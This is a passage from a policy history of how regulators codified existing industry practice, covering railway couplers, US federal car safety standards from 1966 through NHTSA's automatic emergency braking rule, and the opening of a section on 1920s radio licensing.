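European railways are now trying to replace it with digital automatic coupling, which joins wagons and connects their brake pipes, power and data lines. In 2021 a European delivery programme selected one design from several prototypes. The German-led test project ended on 2 June 2026, and RAILTARGET reports that its organisers showed what they called Europe's first commercial freight train with the new coupler, hauling limestone in Germany. Larger commercial trials will start in 2027. In September 2026 Germany committed almost €36 million to further testing, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026). The EU has not set a date for making the coupler compulsory.

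Existing law is one of the obstacles to changing couplers in Europe. UNIFE's *Locomotives fitted with DAC* (2026), a position paper from the rail suppliers' association, says that EU rules make a 2020 crash standard mandatory for locomotives. Locomotives will need hybrid couplers while old and new wagons run side by side, but the standard does not cover a hybrid coupler when it is set up for the old kind of coupler. Engineers wrote the standard for the equipment in use at the time, and now that the rules require it, locomotive makers have trouble getting anything else approved.

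### How long the Janney design has lasted

In the terms set out earlier, the 1893 Act *replaced* the most common early practice, the link and pin, and *kept* the coupler that the Master Car Builders had recommended six years before. It kept the design indirectly, because once all couplers had to lock with one another, the obvious choice was the type that the trade association had endorsed and any foundry could make. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *#267 Janney Coupler*, the coupler was the industry standard by 1916 and is now on 1.4 million freight cars.

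Hand braking disappeared more gradually. In 1903 Congress required power brakes on half the cars in a train, and the ICC raised the share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. In 1958 Congress returned to the method it had used for drawbars. It told the ICC to adopt the rules for installing, maintaining and repairing power brakes written by the Association of American Railroads, by then the industry's trade body. The ICC could change those rules only after a hearing and only for safety.

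Required drawbar heights have hardly changed. In 1910 Congress gave the ICC power to change them, but the Code of Federal Regulations still sets a maximum of 34½ inches and a minimum of 31½ on standard-gauge track.

The coupler is not fully automatic. Trains magazine points out that workers still connect the air hoses by hand after the cars join. A coupler that also connected the hoses would need to lock with the existing ones or be fitted to nearly every car at once. That would be true without the Act, as it was in the 1880s, but the Act adds a legal penalty for any company that tries an incompatible design alone. Nobody has shown that switching would be worth the expense, so this is not clearly a harmful lock-in. The Janney type has been the trade standard for 139 years, and for more than 120 of them the law has required any rival to work with it.

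## The first federal car safety standards, 1966 to 1968

Americans had been driving for about seventy years before Congress let a federal agency set safety rules for the design of every new car. By then about 50,000 people a year were dying on the country's roads. The railroads of the 1880s had known that the link and pin coupler maimed their workers, but car manufacturers maintained that design had little to do with the deaths.

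### Safety as the driver's problem

In 1896 *Horseless Age*, a magazine for early motorists, promised that cars would prevent accidents because they would not shy or run away as horses did. Three years later a car killed a New York businessman near Central Park, the first known death of its kind. As deaths climbed, the highway safety movement argued that there would be few accidents if people drove properly. According to Bunch and Kubacki, manufacturers extended this argument to say that, because drivers caused the accidents, a manufacturer had to build a car that was safe in ordinary use but had no duty to consider what happened to its occupants in a crash. The public and the courts accepted this for decades.

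Most of the technical rules came from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), founded in 1905. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* calls SAE the primary source of vehicle safety rules for many decades. SAE's standards were voluntary, but state governments often copied them when they regulated brakes, headlamps and windshield wipers, so some were in state regulations long before 1966.

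The companies did pay some attention to design. General Motors set up a safety department in about 1950 and Chrysler in about 1952, and Ford appointed a safety engineer in 1955. Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, thought the government might intervene if the industry did nothing. For 1956, Ford added safety features to a car and advertised them. According to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), a history written for the Federal Highway Administration, the car did not sell and the industry dropped safety from its advertising. Bunch and Kubacki are less sure that such efforts failed, because the results are hard to judge and some authorities think they paid off. But most of the industry believed they had not, and budgeted very little for safety research.

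A few doctors who saw the results of crashes thought instead that some accidents were inevitable, so cars should protect the people in them. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) calls this approach crashworthiness, as opposed to crash avoidance, and argues that whoever controlled the definition of the risk had more influence over who had to deal with it. Education and policing were the remedy if the risk was a careless driver, but the manufacturer had to act if it was a rigid steering column.

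### Nader and the Senate hearings

In March 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. That November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry and the safety groups it helped to fund. Nader distinguished two collisions in every crash, first when the car hits something and then when the people inside hit the car. In testimony in February 1966, he argued that nobody could make drivers behave perfectly, but a safer car would protect people whatever the driver did.

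General Motors had hired an investigator to look for information that would discredit Nader. When two men followed Nader into a Senate office building, the subcommittee's counsel told Ribicoff he thought the incident would get a strong safety bill passed. The company's president apologised at a televised hearing in March, and Nader's book became a bestseller. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House by 317 to 0 in August. *Automotive News*, a trade paper, complained that the law stripped the industry of its freedom, but Ford's John Bugas, who had represented the manufacturers at the hearings, called it constructive.

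### What the 1966 Act ordered

President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, giving the federal government authority over the design of every new car for the first time. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to set performance standards for new vehicles, a duty that moved to the new Department of Transportation in 1967. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Companies could not sell a new vehicle that failed a standard, and each violation carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series.

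Section 103(h) required the Secretary to issue initial standards "based upon existing safety standards" by 31 January 1967, 144 days after the signing, and new and revised ones by 31 January 1968. Congress evidently expected a quick first set and a more considered second one, but it could not guarantee that the second would go much further.

Under section 103(d) of the Act, once a federal standard covered some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state could enforce only an identical rule, though it could demand more of the vehicles it bought for itself. A modest federal standard therefore prevented states from setting stricter rules for everyone else. Under section 108(c), a company that complied with a federal standard could still face a common-law claim for damages.

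The new agency, under the physician William Haddon, asked for suggestions on 8 October 1966 and published its proposals in the Federal Register (1966) on 3 December. It issued the initial standards on 31 January 1967, the deadline, and they appeared in the Federal Register (1967) three days later. Haddon (1967) explained in an *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to a lawyer, that the brake standard applied only to passenger cars built on or after 1 January 1968. A standard for head restraints followed in February 1968.

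### Where the first standards came from

Bunch and Kubacki list 22 standards in the first group and give a source for each.

| Source | What the standards covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing standards | Control location, gear-shift sequence, wipers, hydraulic brakes, reflecting surfaces, tires, tire selection, mirrors, interior protection, steering column (two standards), door latches, seats, seat-belt anchorages, fuel tank | 15 |
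| A purchasing standard combined with an SAE standard | Lighting | 1 |
| SAE standards | Defrosting, brake hoses | 2 |
| An American Standards Association standard | Window glass | 1 |
| Current industry practice | Seat-belt installation | 1 |
| Commerce Department regulations | Seat-belt assemblies | 1 |
| No supporting research | Wheel nuts and discs | 1 |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys the federal government's cars, drew up the purchasing standards from 1964 on instructions from Congress. Congress wanted manufacturers to add safety equipment to those cars, so the standards were partly a government initiative and not just a description of what companies were already selling. Some were also very recent. NHTSA's *FMVSS Interpretation*, a reply to a lawyer's 1972 letter, traces one paragraph of the interior-protection standard to a GSA text of 15 July 1966, less than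 two months before Johnson signed the Act.

Several of the government sources nevertheless repeated the industry's work. The notice of the Commerce Department's seat-belt rules in the Federal Register (1964) describes them as "essentially the same as" an SAE standard approved three weeks earlier. The seat standard came through the GSA but began as an SAE recommendation. Bunch and Kubacki credit three other standards wholly or partly to SAE, so at least five of the 22 were based on SAE documents.

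Other GSA standards followed company practice more directly. General Motors had done the original research for the steering-column limit, and the industry had begun the research behind the companion standard on the column's backward movement. The industry had also agreed on a common gear-shift sequence. Every production car already had the required wipers, and all standard cars had the required door latches. Bunch and Kubacki give no earlier source for the other nine GSA standards, so the industry's share of the whole set is uncertain.

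### How much the manufacturers minded

Bunch and Kubacki report that manufacturers supported every initial standard except No. 211, on wheel nuts and discs, and that their cars already had most of the required features. The evidence for the industry's attitude is an informal paper by Arch Doty, who monitored the standards for the manufacturers' trade association until he retired in February 1977. Doty was well placed to know, but he was writing ten years later, when newer and more expensive rules may have made the early ones seem more acceptable.

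The industry sued over the original Standard No. 201, on protection inside the car, and the agency dropped that version and worked out another with the companies. Ford wrote to Haddon on 1 January 1967 that it supported the purpose of the Act, but that manufacturers could not meet many of the standards in the time allowed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of the features were already in place. However, Ford was responding to the December proposals, and the final versions may have required less. A company could also have had a feature on some models and needed time to add it to the rest.

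Where a feature was already on every car, the law required a practice that would very probably have continued anyway. The steering column standard had more effect, because it made most of General Motors' competitors adopt an existing technology that they were not yet using.

### The steering column

General Motors adopted a steering column that collapses under a driver's chest. Researchers, mainly at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratories, had identified this design as one of the most promising ways to prevent deaths and injuries. Manufacturers, chiefly a General Motors division that made steering gear, then worked on it for more than eight years. Regulators adopted the result in the 1967 standard.

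In October 1967, before the standard had taken effect, the agency proposed to tighten it by setting a maximum pressure on the chest and limiting how quickly the force could build up. Chrysler replied that nobody knew enough about what a human chest could tolerate, and Volkswagen doubted that anyone could measure the area of contact accurately. The agency dropped the proposal.

The more ambitious 1970 proposal would have raised the impact speed from 15 to 20 miles per hour and lowered the permitted force from 2,500 pounds. Bunch and Kubacki's account gives the new limit as 1,800 pounds in one place and 1,200 in another. The proposal was difficult to meet partly because the column would have needed more distance to stop the dummy. At a steady force, that distance grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as the force rises, so the proposal would have required about two and a half times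 the distance of the 1967 standard at 1,800 pounds, and nearly four times at 1,200. Manufacturers also pointed out that the agency was proposing automatic crash protection at almost the same time, and that the two designs would conflict.

The one change that succeeded came from General Motors, which asked in 1974 to exempt cars with air bags. Only American Motors objected, and the agency granted the exemption in 1975. J. J. Keller's *Standard No. 203; Impact protection for the driver* (2025) shows that it still applies to vehicles that pass the frontal-crash test by means other than seat belts.

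New cars now have air bags, so the 2,500-pound limit applies to very few of them, which is partly why it has lasted. Drivers no longer depend on 1967 engineering, but the old rule might have delayed the air bag if General Motors had not secured the exemption.

### The seat back

Standard No. 207 sets how much force a seat back must withstand without giving way backwards, as when another car hits from behind. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024) traces it to a recommended practice that SAE issued in November 1963. Engineers measure the strength as a turning force in inch-pounds, multiplying the push by its height above a pivot. SAE had recommended 4,250 inch-pounds, measured about the rear attachments of the seat frame. The 1967 standard required 3,300, measured about the hip of a seated person, and the agency did not explain the change. SAE changed its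 own figure and reference point to match in 1968, and neither requirement has changed since.

The federal seat-strength standard required little of manufacturers. In 1969 Derwyn Severy, a crash researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended a strength of 100,000 inch-pounds, about thirty times the federal figure. In 1976 he reported that production seats from new and thirty-year-old cars were remarkably similar in strength. They substantially exceeded the standard, he found, but yielded too much in all but light impacts. Because seats had met the standard decades before it existed, it could hardly have caused their design.

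Since 1969, the standard for head restraints has set the effective minimum for seat-back strength. It required a head restraint to withstand a 200-pound push 25 inches above the hip, and the seat back had to bear the same load, which comes to 5,000 inch-pounds. No. 207 requires only 132 pounds at that height. A stricter head restraint rule issued in 2004 raised the effective minimum to about 5,790 inch-pounds but left No. 207 unchanged.

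People have repeatedly tried to change the seat standard. In 1974 Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group asked for a crash test with a dummy in the seat, and NHTSA proposed one that would have limited the seat back to 45 degrees of rotation. Tests on human bodies at the University of New Mexico did not settle whether rigid or yielding seats were safer. The agency ranked the proposal as low priority in 1978, received no comments and closed it in 1979.

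In 1989 two engineers, Kenneth Saczalski and Alan Cantor, revived the effort to strengthen the seat standard by petitioning NHTSA. Saczalski wanted a requirement of 56,000 inch-pounds, 17 times the existing one. Most of the industry opposed any increase, citing its own crash data, but Mercedes-Benz supported one and said it already designed its seats to limit the danger. NHTSA granted the petitions, which committed it only to considering a rule, and then spent more than a decade on research. In 1998 another petitioner, Hogan, asked it to suspend the standard because companies were citing compliance in court to defend their seats. Compliance was not a complete defence under the Act, but juries could still hear about it. NHTSA closed the matter in 2004 without finding that a change was unwarranted.

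NHTSA has been cautious about requiring stiffer seats because they might cause more whiplash. A seat that gives way absorbs some of the crash energy and may spare the neck, while a stiffer one keeps the occupant in place and stops the seat from collapsing onto a child behind. In NHTSA's data, rear impacts severe enough for a car to need towing cause about 3,800 serious or worse injuries a year. The agency roughly estimates 161,000 whiplash injuries a year, including those from lighter crashes, and more than three-quarters of them occur when the car's speed changes by less than 12 miles per hour. If stiffer seats raised the whiplash rate even slightly, they could injure many more people than they protected, though mostly less badly.

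That is a good argument against Saczalski's number but a weaker defence of the existing one, which nobody chose by weighing these injuries against each other. The uncertainty has helped keep the 1967 figure in place, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change it.

Saczalski and Cantor petitioned again in 2014 and 2015. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to begin updating the standard within two years. The agency did so about eight months late, in July 2024, with a notice that granted parts of both petitions and asked for comments on testing seats and head restraints together. Congress required a final rule only if the change would meet the criteria in the 1966 Act, so the agency can still decide not to issue one.

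NHTSA's June 2026 final rule, also titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026), removed an obsolete passage about school buses built before October 2011 but left the strength requirement unchanged. The agency has recently been interested mostly in cutting back old standards. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, notes that in January the agency asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

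### Light trucks and pedestrians

The initial standards mostly covered passenger cars and left out pickups and vans. In his 1978 column *What Happened to High Safety Standards for Vans?*, Nader blames pressure from manufacturers in January 1967 to postpone the rules for other vehicles. When he wrote, light trucks still did not have to meet the car standards for braking, interior padding, head restraints, energy-absorbing steering columns, side doors or roofs. A light pickup or van could need 100 feet more than a sedan to stop from 55 miles per hour.

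Nader was not neutral, but GAO (1978), a report by Congress's investigative arm, also found that light trucks were exempt from many major standards and that their occupants fared worse in crashes. The government extended the standards to trucks one at a time. It extended the seat standard in 1972, and the steering-column standard now covers trucks up to 10,000 pounds. The temporary omission had lasted more than a decade, and sales of the exempt vehicles had grown in that time.

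Pedestrians waited longer for protection than car occupants did. The Act's definition of safety covered "the public", so the agency could have regulated the shape of a car's front end. Saylor's 2022 law review article, *The Road to Transportation Justice*, shows that NHTSA's researchers had identified the danger to pedestrians, and to people in smaller cars, by the mid-1970s. The agency repeatedly postponed rules on both and eventually abandoned them. Saylor attributes this to a habit of treating safety as protection for the person who buys the vehicle. More than 6,500 pedestrians died in 2019, the most in thirty years.

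The sources of the first standards fit that explanation. The agency took most of its list from a purchasing standard, which protects the purchaser's own drivers and passengers. Better brakes, lights and mirrors also helped pedestrians, but only No. 211, the standard the industry dismissed as frivolous, was aimed mainly at them. It dealt with wheel nuts and hubcaps that could injure pedestrians and cyclists.

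The government also stopped using its purchasing to try out stricter safety rules. The GSA's requirements had allowed this on a small share of the market until they became the general minimum. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the GSA to start writing advanced standards for government vehicles again, above that minimum.

### How many lives the standards saved

The Act *replaced* one early practice, in which manufacturers alone decided how safe a car should be, but *kept* most of the equipment they had chosen. Replacing that practice was a large change because an agency could now require a company to adopt a feature. Later rules on other equipment, such as electronic stability control, rest on the same power.

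Deaths per 100 million miles travelled fell by 9 percent between 1956 and 1966, from 6.05 to 5.50, and by 41 percent over the next ten years, to 3.25. The standards don't explain the whole difference, because better roads and emergency care also contributed. To isolate the effect of the equipment, Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, estimated that technologies associated with the federal standards saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, as the Congressional Research Service reports. The count starts before the Act and includes much later equipment, such as air bags, so it overstates the number of lives the law saved.

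Seat belts account for 329,715 of those lives, more than half. They are also the clearest case of codification in the set, since Bunch and Kubacki give current industry practice as the only source of the installation standard. Belts became much more effective after NHTSA required combined lap and shoulder belts in 1974. The number of lives they saved each year then rose from about 800 to 6,000 after many states let police ticket people who did not wear them, so the older view that safety depended on how people behaved in their cars had been partly right.

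## How US car regulators came to codify what manufacturers already did

Congress expected the new car safety agency to start from existing standards and then go beyond them. The 1966 Act allowed technology forcing, or requiring safety features that the industry would not have adopted on its own. But by the 2000s, NHTSA was mostly requiring equipment that manufacturers had already installed in many of their cars or had promised to install. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), explain this as an adaptation, since the agency had lost in court or angered Congress when it tried to force technology but met little objection when it codified existing practice.

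### Evidence that nobody could supply

NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Companies could sue as soon as the agency issued a rule, before anyone had tried to comply with it. Judges wanted real-world evidence that the required equipment was practicable, but little existed because few vehicles had the equipment, which was why the agency required it.

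Truck brakes show how this worked. In the early 1970s NHTSA proposed requiring heavy vehicles to stop from 60 miles per hour within about 217 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes, which were common on aircraft but not on road vehicles. The industry resisted, and the agency lengthened the allowed distance four times, to 293 feet by 1976. The truck maker PACCAR and others had already sued, and in 1978 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency needed more convincing data from trucks with antilock brakes in actual use before it could enforce the standard.

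American manufacturers then stopped developing antilock brakes. One supplier, A-C Sparkplug, made about 180,000 units a year before the ruling and about 500 in 1984. The court had asked for evidence from the road, but without the requirement the industry no longer had a reason to produce it. The evidence eventually came from Europe and Australia, where manufacturers had put 2.4 million units into service by 1991. NHTSA required antilock brakes on heavy vehicles in 1995, in a rule modelled on a European directive. In 2009 it set a stopping distance of 250 feet for nearly all truck tractors, about what it had proposed in 1971.

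In the agency's best-known defeat, a court in 1972 rejected most of its first rule on passive restraints because the rule did not describe the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Passive restraints are devices, such as air bags, that protect people without any action on their part. The ruling left manufacturers one other way to comply, an ignition interlock that prevented a car from starting until the driver buckled up, and they fitted it to 1974 models.

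Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. Safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but in October 1974 Congress banned it, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA took the blame for the interlock, although the agency had originally opposed it. Lee Iacocca of Ford had championed the device, and it became an option in the standard after Ford officials met President Nixon.

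### Why recalls were easier

The law that banned the interlock also strengthened NHTSA's power to recall defective vehicles, which Congress had added to the 1966 Act almost as an afterthought. It required manufacturers to repair recalled cars free of charge, doubled fines, and gave the agency the power to demand documents.

Courts were also much more favorable to recalls than to rules. In a series of cases in the mid-1970s, NHTSA established that it needed to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not have to explain the failures or show that anyone had crashed. Reasonably foreseeable misuse by owners, such as overloading, did not excuse the manufacturer. White House economists began to review the costs and benefits of safety standards, but not of recalls.

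Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980. Their effect on safety is doubtful, because few crashes result from defects. A 2008 NHTSA study attributed 2.4 percent of crashes to the vehicle's condition, and some of those involved poor maintenance. Unlike most recalls, a safety standard can protect people when the driver makes a mistake.

Within the agency, lawyers and cost-benefit analysts also gained influence over the engineers, and the head of rulemaking, who believed in technology forcing, ended up at a research site in rural Ohio. Mashaw and Harfst call 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. The agency still issued rules, but few had a measurable effect on safety.

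### Stability control

Rulemaking picked up again after 2002. NHTSA issued eight major safety rules between 2003 and 2013, seven of them on direct orders from Congress. According to Mashaw and Harfst, all eight largely required technology that manufacturers already sold, had promised or could easily adopt.

The rule on electronic stability control accounted for more than half of the benefits the agency claimed for the whole group. The system brakes individual wheels automatically when a driver is losing control. Congress ordered a standard in 2005, and NHTSA completed it in April 2007, seven months after proposing it. NHTSA took its definition of the system from an SAE report and based the performance test on what 2006 models could do, so 98 percent of existing systems passed. Manufacturers had installed stability control in 29 percent of 2006 light vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent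 by the 2011 model year. The rule required 95 percent that year and all new light vehicles the next, with a few exceptions. The average cost was $58 per vehicle.

NHTSA estimated that stability control on every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of them, apparently because manufacturers already planned to install the system on 71 percent of vehicles. The credited lives are 26 to 29 percent of the total, close to the remaining 29 percent of vehicles that the rule covered.

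Mashaw and Harfst think the rule's true effect was smaller still. The agency could credit the rule with saving those lives every year only if manufacturers would otherwise have stopped at 71 percent forever. Ford had already announced that it would put the system in all its vehicles, and a company that omitted a cheap feature most competitors offered would have risked lawsuits over defective design. Extending the trend in installations, they conclude that the industry would probably have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without a rule, which would mean the rule only brought the date forward.

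The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It assumes that, without the rule, installation would have risen at a constant rate from 29 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2011, and then at another constant rate to 100 percent in either 2012 or 2015.

| Model year | Required by the rule | Without it, full adoption in 2012 | Without it, full adoption in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 55% | 54% | 54% |
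| 2010 | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| 2011 | 95% | 71% | 71% |
| 2012 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 2013 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 2014 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The yearly gaps add up to a number of extra vehicles with stability control equal to between 37 and 80 percent of one year's production. When the number of cars on the road is steady, a feature fitted to all of them saves as many lives in one year as it saves over the lifetimes of the cars built in one year. On these assumptions, the rule saved roughly 2,000 to 7,700 lives in total. Under NHTSA's method, it saves about that many every one to three years, indefinitely.

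The argument is weakest in assuming that the trend would have continued to 100 percent. In 2002 the agency noted that the share of light vehicles with antilock brakes had stayed at about 63 percent for several years. Those brakes cost about $240 and had no proven effect on deaths, so they may be a poor guide to the adoption of a cheap device that clearly saved lives. Still, without a rule, some manufacturers of inexpensive cars might not have installed it. Mashaw and Harfst accept that the 1966 Act aimed in part to spread safety features from luxury cars to cheaper ones, and that the new rules served that aim.

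In the terms set out earlier, the 2007 rule *kept* the industry's practice nearly unchanged. It was also very hard to challenge in court, because no manufacturer could plausibly argue that a system it already sold was impracticable.

### A promise becomes a rule

Side-impact protection went from a voluntary commitment to a legal requirement in less than four years. In December 2003 the manufacturers' trade association and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced that at least half of participating companies' vehicles would meet new criteria for protecting people in side crashes by September 2007, and all of them by September 2009.

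Six months after the announcement, NHTSA proposed to tighten its side-impact standard. Congress ordered it to do so in 2005, and the agency issued the final rule in September 2007. The rule added a crash test against a pole, which in practice required side air bags. NHTSA said it had taken care to keep the rule consistent with the technology behind the industry's promise, so that it wouldn't discourage companies from keeping that promise.

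The rule went further than the 2003 commitment, which dealt only with head injuries to the driver. It also covered the front passenger and measured forces on the chest and abdomen. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that this made much difference, because 38 percent of cars already had side air bags that protected the chest and abdomen in 2002, and companies were competing to offer more. The rule altered the practice only modestly, and manufacturers later obtained an extra year to comply.

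A 2011 rule meant to keep people from being thrown out of side windows is more direct evidence that old court cases still mattered. During the comment period, the trade association argued that convertibles could not meet the standard, citing the 1972 passive-restraints ruling. NHTSA dropped convertibles from the rule. It also lowered the speed of one test so that manufacturers would need to make fewer changes to existing designs.

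Judges sometimes pushed the agency towards stricter rules. In 2002 NHTSA let manufacturers choose, for three years, between two kinds of tire-pressure warning. The better kind used sensors in the tires and would save an estimated 124 lives a year. The cheaper kind, which White House reviewers had favoured, relied on the antilock brakes, missed about half of all cases and would save an estimated 79. Safety groups and tire makers sued, and in 2003 a federal appeals court struck down the cheaper option because Congress had ordered a warning for any underinflated tire. Unlike in the 1970s, the rule was now backed by a specific statute.

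### Did rulemaking really slow down?

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes much of this history. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he argued that NHTSA never abandoned rulemaking and that the courts do not explain the changes that did occur (Coglianese 2013).

The strongest evidence that court losses did not paralyse NHTSA is the timing of its rules. The agency lost three cases in 1972, including the one on passive restraints, but it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. The number of final rules did fall later, from an average of 49 a year in the agency's first decade to 19 in its second, but the sharp drop in proposed rules came after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974.

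The recall figures do not fit well either. The totals that Mashaw and Harfst use include recalls that manufacturers started themselves. Coglianese counted only the defect recalls that NHTSA initiated, and found that they fell after the 1972 losses, rose briefly after the agency's court victories in the mid-1970s, and then fell again.

Coglianese also found 23 court decisions on NHTSA's safety rules since 1967, and the agency won completely in 61 percent of them. That is consistent with six losses in the ten early cases, because if the 23 include those ten, the agency won about ten of the later thirteen. The win rate alone cannot show whether the courts were never very hostile or NHTSA had learned to write rules that nobody could successfully challenge.

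Coglianese suggests three other explanations. A new agency issues many rules at first because none are in place, and then has fewer left to write. Public support fell after the interlock, and NHTSA's budget shrank from 1972. Coglianese also points to the early rules that codified SAE standards. On that view, NHTSA began with codification, tried technology forcing for a few years and then returned to codification.

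Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules reveals little about what they do. This is persuasive up to a point. Coglianese points out that safety standards added an average of $760 to the cost of a car between 1991 and 2001, compared with $268 between 1968 and 1978. But according to NHTSA's figures, almost all of the increase after 1974 came from upgrades to two old standards, for air bags and side impacts, and it was Congress that required air bags in both front seats.

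The two accounts are therefore less opposed than they look. Coglianese shows that NHTSA kept issuing rules, and Mashaw and Harfst show that the later ones required little that was new. The timing suggests that Congress, more than the courts, caused the general slowdown. Judicial review still seems the best explanation in particular cases, above all antilock truck brakes, where production collapsed after a ruling. Mashaw and Harfst's broader claim that courts, Congress and the White House together made ambitious rules too risky is probably right, but it is hard to test, because a retreat under pressure from any of the three would confirm it.

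### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking systems detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes if the driver does not. Their recent history is a useful test because this time NHTSA did not simply codify what the industry had promised.

In 2016 NHTSA and IIHS negotiated a pledge from 20 manufacturers, which together sold more than 99 percent of American light vehicles, to make automatic emergency braking standard. They would fit it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and to at least 95 percent of all those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met both targets. The performance requirement was low. A car passed if it slowed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both.

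In 2021 Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of the system, so NHTSA could have followed its approach to stability control and written the manufacturers' pledge into law without resistance. It decided that this was not enough, because the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 miles per hour.

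The standard for automatic emergency braking requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 62 miles per hour. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and darkness. The brakes must apply automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The agency doubted that consumer ratings alone would spread pedestrian detection as quickly as other features, because it protects people outside the car.

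Manufacturers asked NHTSA to change the rule to allow contact at speeds below 6.2 miles per hour and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024. It acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing but said that this did not make it impracticable.

The argument was mostly about one car, the only model that avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario in NHTSA's 2023 tests of braking for a vehicle ahead. Even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. The trade association said that one car succeeding some of the time did not show what the whole industry could do, and that the test cars had been designed only to meet the 2016 pledge. NHTSA concluded that if a car designed for the pledge and priced below the market average could already come this close, others could comply by 2029. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests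 at 43.5 miles per hour, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target every time rose from 10 percent to 56 percent in one model year.

The industry sued over the automatic emergency braking rule on 17 January 2025. In a press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, said it supported the technology and noted that its members had already kept their 2016 promise. It called the no-contact requirement "practically impossible with available technology" and said it would have preferred the European standard, which allows a system to reduce the severity of a collision instead of preventing it.

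No court has ruled on the merits. Three days after the suit was filed, the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules, and the court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that it was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. The announcement, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says the technology has not improved as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for comments on whether the core requirements are practicable, so it may weaken them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance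 Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

The 2024 rule shows that NHTSA can still go well beyond industry practice when Congress orders a standard, which Mashaw and Harfst in 2017 thought unlikely without some fundamental change. What followed fits their account better, since this demanding rule drew a lawsuit, unlike the stability-control rule, and the agency is now retreating. But the retreat followed a change of administration rather than a defeat in court, and the evidence from the 2025 models may justify some of it.

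The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA finalises the change. Until then, the only minimum that nearly the whole industry shares is the 2016 pledge, which a car can meet by slowing from 25 miles per hour to 15.

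## Radio licensing in the United States, 1912 to 1934

A radio station prevents others nearby from using its frequency, whereas a car company that meets a safety standard does not stop its competitors from meeting it too. When Congress passed its first law for broadcasting in 1927, hundreds of American stations were already on the air, more than there was room for, so the law had to settle which ones could stay.

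### Why nearby stations need different frequencies

A radio set picks up every signal on the frequency it is tuned to, so a listener can follow a programme only if its signal is much stronger than all the others combined. If two stations in one city use the same frequency, both signals are strong in most homes and the listener hears a jumble. If the frequencies differ slightly, the set also whistles at a pitch equal to the difference.

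Stations on neighbouring frequencies can also interfere with each other, because each broadcast spreads slightly to either side of its nominal frequency and the receivers of the 1920s were poor at separating strong signals. American regulators settled on channels 10 kilohertz (kHz) apart, with 50 kHz between stations in the same large city.

Distance keeps stations from interfering with each other during the day, but not at night. Foust (2000) explains in *Big Voices of the Air* that part of every signal travels up into the sky. By day it escapes into space, but at night an upper layer of the atmosphere bends it back to the ground hundreds of miles away. A station too faint to follow from 700 miles away can still disturb another station 1,000 miles away. To reach distant farms after dark, a station therefore needs a frequency that almost no other station in the country is using, which broadcasters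 call a clear channel.

### Licences on request

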